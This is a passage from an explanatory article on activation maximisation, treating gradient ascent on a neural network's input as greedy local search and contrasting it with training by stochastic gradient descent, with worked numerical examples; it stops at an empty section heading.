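# Gradient ascent on a network's input as greedy local search, compared with training by stochastic gradient descent

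## What does it mean to optimise an input instead of a network?

Input optimisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network by changing its input while leaving the network itself unchanged. An image classifier, for example, takes in a picture and outputs a score for each category it can distinguish, such as "banana" or "school bus". To optimise the input, a researcher picks one number inside the network or at its output, and a program changes the picture in small steps to increase that number. Researchers call the procedure activation maximisation when the number is the response of a chosen part of the network.

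Training a network and optimising its input rely on the same calculus. In both cases a program works out how tiny changes in many numbers would affect a single number, the objective, and then makes the small change that looks best. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) observe in their review of deep learning that training this way usually finds good weights surprisingly quickly. But *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), reports that applying the same approach to an image with no further guidance often produces an unrecognisable picture, even though the network's response to it is very high.

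### The network as a function

An image network is a function f(x; θ). The input x is the image, a list of numbers giving the brightness of every pixel in every colour. Nguyen and colleagues use a classifier called CaffeNet for most of their examples. It takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, so x has 154,587 numbers. The parameters θ, also called weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. LeCun and colleagues compare the weights to knobs and estimate that a typical system in 2015 had perhaps hundreds of millions of them.

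The function consists of layers, each with many units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. A very common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images when most of this work began, many units share one set of weights and apply it at different positions in the picture. These units form a channel, which responds to the same local pattern wherever it appears.

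The last layer of a classifier gives one number per category, the class score or logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If S_c is the logit of category c, its probability is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all categories k. LeCun and colleagues print seven scores that one network gave to a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog: 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian, and 1 or less for the other four. Softmax over these seven scores alone gives "Samoyed" a probability above 99.99 per cent. A probability therefore depends on all the scores together, whereas a logit belongs to one category.

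### The training loop

Both kinds of optimisation need a gradient. The gradient of an objective is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each number that the search may change. Each derivative is the rate at which the objective would rise if that number alone increased slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient using the chain rule of calculus. If a small change in one quantity produces a change three times as large in a second, and a change in the second produces one twice as large in a third, then the third changes six times as much as the first. Backpropagation applies this rule layer by layer, from the output back to the layer where the image enters.

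Supervised learning, the most common form of training, needs a large set of correctly labelled images. The program takes a few of them, computes the network's outputs, and measures the error with an objective called the loss. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with another few images until the average loss stops falling. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It is called stochastic because a few images give only a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole set. Testing the trained network on images outside the training set shows whether it has learned anything general.

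The same backward pass can also give the derivatives with respect to the pixels. Duke University's lecture slides *Back-Propagation and Networks for Recognition* list these last, in brackets. Input optimisation uses only these derivatives, which training doesn't need because it leaves the images unchanged.

### The input loop

The input loop starts from a finished network and leaves θ alone. The program begins with some image x, which may be random noise or a photograph, and runs it through the network to obtain the activation a of the chosen unit. Backpropagation then gives ∂a/∂x, the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image,

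x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

and goes round again with the new image. The number η is the step size, which people choose by trial. The loop ends when the activation has reached some target or after a set number of steps; Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, always take 1,000.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a unit's activation is a = 2x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (2, −1). At the image (1, 1), the activation is 1. A step with η = 0.1 changes the image to (1.2, 0.9) and raises the activation to 1.5. The step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, each in proportion to its effect on the activation. This unit's gradient is the same at every image, but in a deep network the gradient varies with the image, so the program has to recompute it after each step.

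The update has a plus sign where training has a minus sign because training lowers a loss, while this procedure raises a unit's output, as a lecture at UT Arlington explains. Ascent on a is the same as descent on −a, and *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, recommends flipping the sign of an objective in this way to maximise it with a minimisation algorithm.

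### Where activation maximisation comes from

The name and the method go back to a technical report from the Université de Montréal, in which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, asked what individual units in the upper layers of a network compute. For a unit in the first layer the answer is easy to display, because it has one weight per pixel and the weights themselves form a picture. A unit in the third layer has no such picture, since its inputs are the activations of other units. Erhan and colleagues proposed to look for the image that excites the unit most:

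x* = arg max h_ij(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here h_ij is the activation of unit i in layer j before the non-linear function is applied, and θ is fixed at its trained values. "Arg max" means the x at which the activation is greatest. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, which measures the image's overall strength, and ρ is a constant.

For the two-pixel unit, doubling both pixels doubles any positive activation, so there is no best image without a limit on the norm. With the norm held at 1, the best image is about (0.89, −0.45), which points in the direction of the weights and gives an activation of about 2.24. In general, the best image for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its weights, so the definition agrees with the older practice of displaying the weights. Higher layers have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues searched by gradient ascent.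 They drew each pixel at random between 0 and 1, then repeatedly stepped along the gradient and rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset, until the activation had nearly stopped rising. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit because it may not find the best image.

A simpler approach is to run a large collection of real pictures through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties with this. One has to decide how many pictures to keep and how to work out what they have in common, and perhaps only part of each picture matters, with no easy way to tell which. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the second difficulty with a photograph of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could have caused a high activation. They add that the collection may not contain the most informative pictures.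 In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue for synthesising images because it separates causes from correlations. Whatever appears in an image built from nothing is there because it raised the activation, not because it tends to accompany something else that does.

That argument seems right, but it assumes a person can interpret the resulting image. Real photographs are always interpretable. They also show a range of things that excite a unit to different degrees, whereas optimisation generally gives a single extreme example, as *Feature Visualization* acknowledges. Many researchers therefore look at both photographs and optimised images.

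### What people maximise, and why

The quantity a can be the activation of one unit, the total response of a channel or a whole layer, or the output for a class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to the class outputs of a large classifier trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Instead of fixing the norm of the input, they subtracted a penalty for large pixel values and maximised S_c(x) − λ‖x‖², where S_c(x) is the output for class c and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty that steers the search away from unwanted images is called a regulariser.

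Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit S_c rather than the probability P_c because the softmax formula makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes. A program can therefore raise the probability of "Samoyed" either by raising the Samoyed score or by lowering the scores for papillon and Pomeranian, and an image made the second way need not look much like a Samoyed. They also tried maximising the probability and found the pictures less distinct. *Feature Visualization* reports the same result but suggests another possible cause, that the softmax function just makes the optimisation harder.

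Most of this work aims at feature visualisation, which means making pictures that help a person understand what a part of a network responds to. Zhu and Cangelosi apply it to convolutional networks and to vision transformers, a newer design that directly relates distant parts of an image. In *SALVE* (2025), the target is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations using a few active features at a time. The target can also lie outside the network. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes synthesising images to drive responses in the human visual cortex, using the gradient from a network-based model of brain activity.

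DeepDream is the use best known to the public. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from a photograph and amplified whatever already activated a chosen layer, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more birdlike with each pass until a detailed bird appeared. Two weeks later they published a code example under the name *DeepDream* (2015). Starting from a photograph can also produce an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged to a person but that the network assigns to a different category. Nguyen and colleagues mention an altered image of a school bus that the network classified as an ostrich.

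### The search as a walk over hilly ground

LeCun and colleagues describe the training objective as a hilly landscape, and the same picture works for images. Each point on the ground stands for one image, with similar images close together, and the height of the ground is the activation. Activation maximisation is then a walk uphill. A local optimum is a summit from which every short step leads down, and the global optimum is the highest summit. A summit's basin of attraction is all the ground from which an uphill walk ends at that summit. A plateau is ground so level that it is hard to tell which way is uphill. A saddle point is like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but rises towards the peaks on either side and falls away in front and behind. The textbook's example is x² − y², which has a gradient of zero at the origin but rises from there along x and falls along y.

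A one-dimensional example from the same chapter shows how the basin in which a search starts determines which peak it reaches. The function, with its sign flipped for ascent, is −x cos(πx) for x between −1 and 2. It has a low peak near x = −0.3, of height 0.18, and a much higher one near x = 1.1, of height 1.05, with a dip near 0.3 between them. A search that takes small uphill steps ends on the low peak if it starts to the left of the dip and on the high peak if it starts to the right.

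Training also has a landscape, but it lies over the space of weights and its height is the average loss, so training moves downhill. When we optimise an input, the frozen weights determine the landscape's shape, and each unit has its own landscape over the same set of images. A landscape over CaffeNet's inputs has 154,587 horizontal directions, compared with two in a drawing of hills, and a single step can move along all of them at once.

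## In what sense is gradient ascent a greedy local search?

Gradient ascent on an image is a form of hill climbing, a search method that also works on problems without gradients. Courses in artificial intelligence often introduce hill climbing with the 8-queens puzzle, in which the player has to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. A hill-climbing program puts one queen at random in each column, then improves the position one move at a time. It scores each position by h, the number of pairs of queens that attack each other, so a solution has h = 0.

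### Hill climbing on a chessboard

At each turn the program can move one queen to another square in its column. Each of the eight queens has seven other squares to move to, so the current position has 56 neighbours, the positions one move away (Gonzalez, *Beyond Classical Search*, course slides, 2016). The program works out h for all of them, moves to the best, and repeats until no neighbour improves on the current position. In an example from Lathrop's course slides *Local search algorithms* (2018), the first position has h = 17 and several neighbours tie for best with h = 12, so the program picks one of them at random.

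This is a local search because the program evaluates only positions one move away, and it is greedy because the program always takes the best of them without evaluating what could follow. Lathrop compares the method to looking for the summit of Everest in thick fog, with amnesia. The fog hides everything except the neighbouring positions, and the amnesia represents the program storing only its current position.

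The program often fails. Lathrop shows a position where only one pair of queens attack each other (h = 1), but each of the 56 possible moves increases h, so the program stops at this local optimum without solving the puzzle. Gonzalez puts the chance of solving the puzzle from a random start at about 0.14, so a program that restarts after each failure needs about seven attempts on average.

### From a list of neighbours to a small ball

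An image has no such list of neighbours, because each of its numbers can change by any amount. One remedy is to allow only changes of a fixed size. Ljunglöf (2013) illustrates this with the problem of siting three airports in Romania to minimise the sum of squared distances from each city to its nearest airport. The three airports have six coordinates in total, so a program that can raise or lower one coordinate at a time by a fixed amount δ has 12 neighbours to compare.

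The same method would work on an image, but very slowly. With two neighbours per number, a CaffeNet image would have 309,174 neighbours, and the program would have to run the network on all of them each time it changed one number.

A search that changes one number at a time can also get stuck on a slope. Take two pixels and the objective f = x₁ + x₂ − 10(x₁ − x₂)², which rewards bright pixels but heavily penalises differences between them. At (0, 0), f = 0. Raising either pixel by 0.5 gives −2, and lowering either gives −3, so a hill climber with δ = 0.5 stops immediately, even though raising both by 0.5 would give 1. Lathrop calls this the ridge problem. The ground rises along a ridge, but all the permitted moves lead down its sides. A smaller δ would get this search moving again, but only in short zigzag steps.

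Gradient ascent removes both difficulties by allowing every move d whose length ‖d‖ is at most some small radius r. The neighbourhood is then a ball around the current image, with infinitely many points in it. To find the best of them, write g for the gradient ∇f(x) at the current image. The first-order Taylor expansion is

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g·d,

where g·d is the sum of each pixel's derivative multiplied by the change to that pixel. The error in this approximation shrinks faster than r does, so in a small enough ball g·d determines which move is best, provided that g isn't zero.

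The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the answer. For any two vectors,

g·d ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖,

and the two sides are equal only when d points in the same direction as g. The best move of length r is therefore d = r g/‖g‖, which gains about r‖g‖. Billy Ian (2018) sets out the same proof for descent, where the best move is along −g.

For the two-pixel unit with gradient (2, −1), no move of length 0.1 raises the activation more than a move along the gradient, which raises it by 0.224. Brightening only the first pixel by 0.1 raises it by 0.2. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by equal amounts, in a move of the same length, raises it by 0.212.

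For CaffeNet, one forward pass and one backward pass compute the whole gradient, so the program finds the best direction without trying any neighbouring images. The method is local because it uses only the derivatives at the current image. Two functions with the same gradient at x produce the same step from x, even if one has a very high peak nearby. The method is greedy because it takes the direction with the largest immediate gain, and it cannot choose a decrease in order to reach a higher value later.

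### How long the step can be

The derivation applies to infinitely small moves, but a program takes finite steps. The update x + ηg moves the image a distance of η‖g‖. The slope may change over that distance, so the step may carry the image past a summit and down the other side.

A limit on how fast the gradient changes turns this worry into a calculation. Suppose there is a constant L such that

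‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of images x and y. Mathematicians then say that the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L. A large L allows sharp bends in the landscape. Along the direction of g, the slope begins at ‖g‖, and after a distance s it is still at least ‖g‖ − Ls. Adding up the slope over the whole step gives the smallest possible gain:

f(x + ηg) − f(x) ≥ η(1 − Lη/2)‖g‖².

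The right-hand side is positive when η is between 0 and 2/L and the gradient isn't zero. *Gradient Methods*, a textbook chapter on optimisation, contains the equivalent result for descent. The proof works for any landscape that has such an L, however many peaks it has. The guaranteed gain is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2L).

These gains add up over many steps. If the objective can't exceed f_max, a search that starts at image x₀ with η = 1/L must, within T steps, reach an image whose gradient has a norm of at most √(2L(f_max − f(x₀))/T). Making this bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. The bound also doesn't determine what kind of point the search reaches, since an image with a near-zero gradient may be near a local maximum, on a plateau or near a saddle point.

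A step size below 2/L is sufficient for improvement, but a larger one can still increase the objective, and large networks often train well with step sizes above 2/L.

ReLU units violate the assumption behind the guarantee. For example, two of them with output weights of −1 produce the function f(x) = −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = −|x|. Its slope is +1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right. Because the slope changes by 2 over an arbitrarily short distance, no constant L can bound its rate of change. With η = 0.3, a step from x = 0.1 goes to x = −0.2 and lowers f from −0.1 to −0.2. A smaller η doesn't prevent this, because any step that starts within η/2 of the maximum still lowers f.

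If a network contains only weighted sums and ReLU units, its landscape over inputs consists of flat, tilted facets that meet at kinks. The first-order Taylor expansion is exact on a single facet, so a step that stays on one gains exactly η‖g‖². This gain is not guaranteed when a step crosses a kink. At almost every image with a non-zero gradient, a short enough step increases the objective, but no single η is small enough for all of these images.

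Lathrop's version of gradient descent deals with this by testing each step. The program computes the objective at the new point and keeps the move if the objective has improved. Otherwise, it rejects the move and tries something else, such as a shorter step. This makes the search strictly greedy but requires some extra forward passes. The basic input loop, with its fixed η, doesn't test its steps this way.

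### A landscape with two peaks

A one-dimensional function shows what strict greed costs. Let

f(x) = exp(−(x + 2)²) + 2 exp(−(x − 2)²).

The function has peaks of height 1 near x = −2 and height 2 near x = 2. Its gradient changes fastest at the higher peak, where L is about 4, so every step with η below 0.5 must increase the function's value. With η = 0.3, a search from x = −1 goes as follows.

| Step | x | Gradient | Height |
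|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.73 | 0.37 |
| 1 | −1.22 | −0.85 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −1.47 | −0.80 | 0.76 |
| 3 | −1.71 | −0.53 | 0.92 |
| 4 | −1.87 | −0.25 | 0.98 |
| 5 | −1.95 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

The first step gains 0.18, well above the 0.06 that the formula guarantees. Every step moves the search away from the higher peak, and it ends at the lower one. To reach the higher peak from x = −1, it would have had to move right, through a dip near x = −0.1 where the height is only 0.05. That dip separates the two basins of attraction, so a search from x = 0, on the other side, climbs to the higher peak, which has height 2.

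At x = 6, the gradient is about −0.000002 and points towards the higher peak. There is no dip in between, but the first step moves x by less than a millionth. After 1,000 steps, the search has moved about 0.0005. It would need roughly 250,000 steps to reach the peak, so for practical purposes x = 6 lies on a plateau.

### "Steepest" depends on the measure of distance

The derivation measured the size of a move by its Euclidean length. Davenport and Romberg qualify the word "steepest" in this way in their lecture notes on optimisation. A different measure of size changes the shape of the neighbourhood and the best move within it.

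If the limit applies to the largest change in any one pixel, the program can change every pixel by the full amount. It should raise pixels with positive derivatives and lower those with negative ones, so the best direction is sign(g), which replaces each derivative with +1, −1 or 0. If the limit applies instead to the total size of the changes, the program should put the whole change into the pixel whose derivative is largest in absolute value.

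A more general measure uses a matrix P to weight changes in different directions, and gives a move d the length √(dᵀPd). P must give every nonzero move a positive length. The best direction is then P⁻¹g, which follows from rescaling the coordinates so that the new length becomes the Euclidean one. With the P in the table below, a change in the first pixel is twice as long as an equal change in the second. The last column shows each rule's move for the unit with gradient (2, −1), scaled to size 1.

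| Size of a move | Best direction | For g = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | g/‖g‖ | (0.89, −0.45) |
| Largest change to any pixel | sign(g) | (1, −1) |
| Sum of the changes | The pixel with the largest derivative | (1, 0) |
| Length under P | P⁻¹g | (0.35, −0.71) |

The differences can be large for real images. Changing every number in a CaffeNet input by one brightness level out of 255 is a tiny move when measured by the largest change to any number. With the numbers scaled to run from 0 to 1, its Euclidean length is about 1.54, slightly more than that of a move that takes two numbers from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

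*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) builds a general account of training methods on this dependence. It defines a steepest-descent step d as the one that minimises the linear estimate of the loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖d‖², where λ is a constant and the norm can be any measure of size. For ascent, this means maximising g·d − (λ/2)‖d‖². With Euclidean length and λ = L, that expression is the guaranteed gain from the previous argument, and the best step is g/L. Gradient ascent with η = 1/L is therefore greedy in the sense that it takes the step with the largest guaranteed gain.

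Bernstein and Newhouse advise choosing the norm to suit the problem, and argue that different layers of weights need different norms. No single norm is correct for images either. People who optimise images make this kind of choice when they precondition the gradient by rescaling or rotating it. The choice doesn't affect which images are local optima, because no small move improves a local optimum, whichever norm is used to measure the move. But it changes the route, so ascent from the same starting image may end at a different peak.

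### Momentum, Adam and large steps

Many programs modify the basic update in ways that make it less greedy. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the new one. In the "heavy ball" form that Davenport and Romberg describe, written here for ascent, the update is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η∇f(xₖ) + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁),

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The search can keep moving in its old direction after the slope has turned against it. On the two-peak landscape, plain gradient ascent from x = −3 with η = 0.3 climbs to the peak near −2 without ever losing height. With β = 0.9, the search passes the peak, goes on to x = −1.27 and falls to a height of 0.59 before it turns back.

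Adam, a very widely used training method, keeps two running averages for each number that it changes. With t for the current step, and leaving out some small corrections, Bernstein and Newhouse write them as

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ,

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²,

and the update moves each number by η mₜ/√vₜ. The first average smooths the gradient over recent steps. The second tracks the size of each derivative, and dividing by its square root cancels most of that size. If β₁ and β₂ are both zero, the averages disappear and what remains is g/√g², which is sign(g). Adam without its averages is therefore steepest ascent when one measures a move by its largest single change. The averages make it less greedy, because old gradients can outweigh the current one and send the search downhill. Bernstein and Newhouse suggest that they smooth out noise in training, but regard their precise role as perhaps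 still an open question.

*Clarifying Shampoo* (2026), a paper on a related training method, points out that sign descent discards the gradient's magnitude. On the two-peak landscape, plain gradient ascent hardly moves from x = 6, but a sign update with η = 0.3 moves 0.3 per step and reaches x = 2.1 in 13 steps. It then alternates between 2.1 and 1.8 indefinitely, because its steps don't shorten near the summit. So whether a gentle slope behaves like a plateau depends partly on the update rule. Where the gradient is exactly zero, sign(g) is also zero, so the sign update doesn't move x either.

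A very long step can also break the greedy rule, and sometimes this helps. From x = −2.5, a step with η = 4 lands near x = 0.62. The height falls from 0.78 to 0.29, but the search is now in the basin of the higher peak and would climb to it if η were set back to 0.3.

None of these methods plans ahead. Their steps can lower the objective because they include past gradients, or because the slope at one point is a poor guide to a distant point, and any later gain is accidental. SGD also departs from strictly greedy search because its gradients are noisy. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) formulates steepest descent for noisy gradients, with a free choice of norm. The resulting step is the steepest for the estimated gradient, but it may not be the steepest for the average loss.

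### Text has no small steps

Gradient ascent needs inputs that can change by small amounts. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "dog" and "grand". Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, which gradient ascent can adjust continuously. But the result usually matches no real token, and replacing it with the nearest one can lose most of the activation, according to *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024).

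Thompson and colleagues therefore search over the tokens themselves. Their method represents each position in the text by a vector with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Backpropagation gives a derivative for each entry. The derivative for another token estimates the effect of mixing in a little of that token, which is impossible in real text. An actual swap changes the new token's entry all the way from 0 to 1, so the estimate may be badly wrong.

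For this reason, the program uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. It takes the 512 most promising tokens for each position, generates 32 new versions of the text with one token changed in each, and runs the model on all of them to see which swaps actually improve the objective. The objective combines the activation with a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability. The program keeps eight texts at once, each with a different weight on that penalty, whereas simple hill climbing keeps only one candidate.

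The search still often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds the program discards all but one of its texts and rebuilds the group. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on a single neuron of Pythia-12B, a language model, starting each time from 12 random tokens. The highest activation found in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron responded strongly to phrases such as "for example", but the weakest runs gave little indication of this.

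They also explain one way single swaps fail. When an important word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone may produce nonsense, even though changing both would improve the text. One-pixel moves get stuck on the ridge for the same reason. Gradient ascent escapes the ridge by changing both pixels together in a small step, but tokens can't be changed in small steps.

### A dispute over the name

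AI courses generally count gradient methods as hill climbing. Gonzalez calls the update x + α∇f(x) steepest-ascent hill climbing, writing α for η, and Lathrop describes gradient descent as hill climbing in continuous spaces. *Greedy Local Search*, a machine-learning lecture from Northwestern University, covers both the queens puzzle and gradient ascent. According to Alex's reading notes, *Local Search in Continuous Spaces (Russell Norvig)*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook also treats continuous problems as a branch of local search.

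Some general reference works define local search or hill climbing in ways that exclude gradient ascent. One objection is that local search explores candidate solutions, while a gradient method relies on derivatives and explores nothing. Another rests on a narrower definition of hill climbing, in which each move changes a single number and the program keeps any change that helps.

The second objection seems weak. Steepest ascent changes only the number with the largest derivative if the size of a move is measured as the sum of its changes, so the two methods differ in their measure of distance. The Northwestern lecture similarly notes that the rule for which states count as neighbours is often implicitly a distance measure.

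The first objection is stronger. The queens program evaluates every neighbour before it moves, whereas gradient ascent estimates the best neighbour from the slope. That estimate can be wrong for a step of any real length, but it becomes reliable as the step shrinks. A program can also test each step and reject any that would lower the value. The name "greedy local search" closely fits gradient ascent with very small or tested steps. It fits a program with momentum or a large fixed step only loosely, although such a program still uses only gradients at points it has already visited.

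## How do input optimisation and training differ in objective and in what is held fixed?

Training and input optimisation can take their gradients from the same backward pass. The first layer of a network shows how. Leaving out the biases, this layer computes

h = Wx,

where x is the image, W is a table of weights with one row for each unit, and h lists the units' sums before the ReLU. The rest of the network turns h into the activation a. When backpropagation reaches the first layer, it has the error signal

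δ = ∂a/∂h.

This is a list with one number per unit, the rate at which a would rise if that unit's sum increased slightly.

The sum for unit i is h_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j. A slight increase in the weight W_ij raises h_i at the rate x_j and leaves the other sums alone. A slight increase in the pixel x_j changes all the sums, each at the rate of its own weight W_ij. By the chain rule,

∂a/∂W_ij = δ_i x_j,

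∂a/∂x_j = Σ_i W_ij δ_i.

In matrix notation, the weight gradient is δxᵀ and the input gradient is Wᵀδ. Once the program has δ, computing either one takes one more multiplication. Higher layers have weight gradients of the same form, with the activations of the layer below in place of x. Training needs the weight gradients for every layer, while input optimisation can skip them.

The gradient for the first-layer weights is calculated by multiplying by the pixel values, while the gradient for the pixels is calculated by multiplying by those weights. If a pixel's value is zero, the weights attached to it get no gradient from it, but the pixel may still have a large one. An image of zeros therefore gives the first-layer weights no gradient, although it can be a good starting point for input optimisation because the biases still activate some units. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image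 of zeros. They had trained their network on images with the average training image subtracted, so they added that average back to the final result.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A small example network has two input pixels and two first-layer units, with weights (1, −1) and (0.5, 1). Each unit's weighted sum goes through a ReLU, and the output a is the sum of the results weighted by v = (1, 2). For the image x = (2, 1), the units' sums are h = (1, 2). Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and a = 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

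Because both units are on, the error signal is just the output weights, δ = (1, 2). The input gradient Wᵀδ is

(1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2, −1 × 1 + 1 × 2) = (2, 1).

The weight gradient δxᵀ has rows (2, 1) for the first unit and (4, 2) for the second. The second row is twice the first because the second unit's output counts twice as much.

An input step with η = 0.1 changes the image to (2.2, 1.1) and leaves the weights unchanged. The sums become (1.1, 2.2) and the activation rises to 5.5.

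For a training step, suppose that the correct output for this image is 3 and that the loss is ½(a − 3)², which starts at 2. The derivative of the loss with respect to a is a − 3 = 2, so the gradient of the loss with respect to W is twice the gradient of a with respect to W. To keep the arithmetic short, the step changes only W and holds v fixed. With a step size of 0.01, the first unit's weights become (0.96, −1.02) and the second unit's become (0.42, 0.96). The same image now gives sums of (0.9, 1.8) and an output of 4.5, and the loss falls to 1.125.

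Both steps moved the output by 0.5, but the second steps differ in size. After the first training step, the factor a − 3 has shrunk to 1.5, so the next one lowers the output by only 0.375, and the steps keep shrinking as the output approaches the target of 3. Activation maximisation has no target, so a second input step raises the activation by 0.5 again, to 6, and a third raises it by the same amount.

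The training step also changed the network's output for images not used in that step. For the image (1, 0), the output fell from 2 to 1.8. If 2 was the correct output, the loss on that image rose from 0 to 0.02. The input step left the output for (1, 0) at 2, because that output depends only on the weights and the image, and the input step changed neither.

### What changes and what stays the same

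| | Training with SGD | Input optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights θ | The image x |
| What stays fixed | The images and their labels | The weights θ |
| Objective | The average loss over many images | One response to one image |
| Number of variables | About 60 million in one well-known classifier | About 150,000 for the same classifier |
| Source of randomness | Initial weights and choice of minibatches | The starting image, and random transformations if the program uses them |
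| Bounds | Usually none, though large weights may incur a penalty | The range of pixel values, often with a limit on the norm or on the distance from a photograph |
| Stopping rule | A time limit, or no further improvement on other images | A target activation or a set number of steps |
| What the result is for | Handling new images | Studying or testing the network, or training it further |

Training searches for weights that lower

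F(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i),

where x_i is one of n training images, y_i is its label and ℓ is the loss on a single image. Every image uses the same θ, so each weight change is a compromise. The two-pixel step made one image's loss slightly worse, but the average over the two images still fell, from 1 to about 0.57. Input optimisation has no sum over images and hence no compromise of this kind. A program that synthesises images for 1,000 classes runs 1,000 separate searches, and none of them affects the others.

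Whether a search goes up or down matters much less. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained networks to control simulated robot arms by reinforcement learning, which raises expected reward. They then used gradient ascent to find images that strongly activated units in the trained networks, so both searches went uphill. Training ran for up to 5,000 rounds, each collecting new experience from 32 parallel simulations, and took a day per network on a single graphics processor. The input search started from a 64 by 64 colour image of random noise (12,288 numbers) and took 20 steps.

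*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives the input size and number of weights for the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, a close relative of CaffeNet. It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and has about 60 million weights, so training it involves roughly 400 times as many variables as optimising one of its inputs. This ratio varies a lot between networks. The four that Zhu and Cangelosi study have between about 4.2 million weights (MobileNet) and 86 million (a vision transformer).

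Pixel values have a fixed range, while weights can take any value. After each step, Dai and colleagues reset any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. This method, called projected gradient ascent, takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest permitted image. The bounds also limit how high the objective can go, whereas the training loss already can't fall below zero.

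Training and input search have different stopping rules because their objectives differ. Training often ends before the loss on the training images reaches its minimum. Bottou and colleagues explain that stopping early often gives a lower error on new images, because later steps may fit peculiarities of the training set. An input search has no measure comparable to error on new images for deciding when to stop.

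### What makes SGD stochastic

The full gradient of F is the average of n gradients, one for each training image. Computing all of them for every step would be slow, so the program draws a small random set B of images, called a minibatch, and updates the weights by

θ ← θ − (η/|B|) Σ_{i∈B} ∇ℓ_i(θ),

where |B| is the number of images in the batch and ℓ_i is the loss on image i. If every image has the same chance of entering the batch, the average of this estimate over all possible batches equals the full gradient. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Minibatch noise is the difference between the estimate from one batch and the full gradient.

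Suppose a training set has four images, and the derivatives of their losses with respect to some weight are 6, 2, −1 and 1. The full derivative is their average, 2. The six possible batches of two images have averages of 4, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which also average 2, but a single batch's average can be far from 2. If the program used one randomly chosen image at a time, it would get −1 a quarter of the time and move the weight the wrong way. Larger batches give less noisy estimates, with a standard deviation of 1.47 for two images compared with 2.55 for one.

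*A Selective Review on Statistical Methods for Massive Data Computation* (2024) traces this use of noisy estimates to papers by Robbins and Monro (1951) and Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952). The main argument for noisy steps is that they take little computation. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Computing the full gradient would take ten times as long as on the small set and give the same answer, while SGD would behave exactly as before. Many real training sets contain a lot of near-duplicates, though not exact copies as in this example.

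Noise matters most near the end of the search. In an example that Bottou and colleagues adapt from Bertsekas, the model has one weight and each image's loss is a parabola. The parabolas' lowest points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the average loss is lowest at 0. If the weight starts far to the left, every image moves it right, so the random choice of image hardly matters. Close to 0, some images move the weight left and others right, and a step is almost as likely to take it away from 0 as towards it. Shrinking the step size lets the search settle, although the noise may also help training move away from poor regions.

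Most programs shuffle the training set and use every image once before repeating any. The gradient from the first batch of each pass is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the full training set, but later batches come only from the remaining images, so the simple argument for unbiasedness doesn't strictly apply to them. Bottou and colleagues note that analysing such schemes often requires specialised techniques.

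In plain input ascent, the objective is one activation for one image, so there is nothing to sample, and backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, apart from rounding. Two runs from the same image with the same step size should produce the same result. Only the starting image can be random, and it isn't when the search starts from an image of zeros.

### Random transformations

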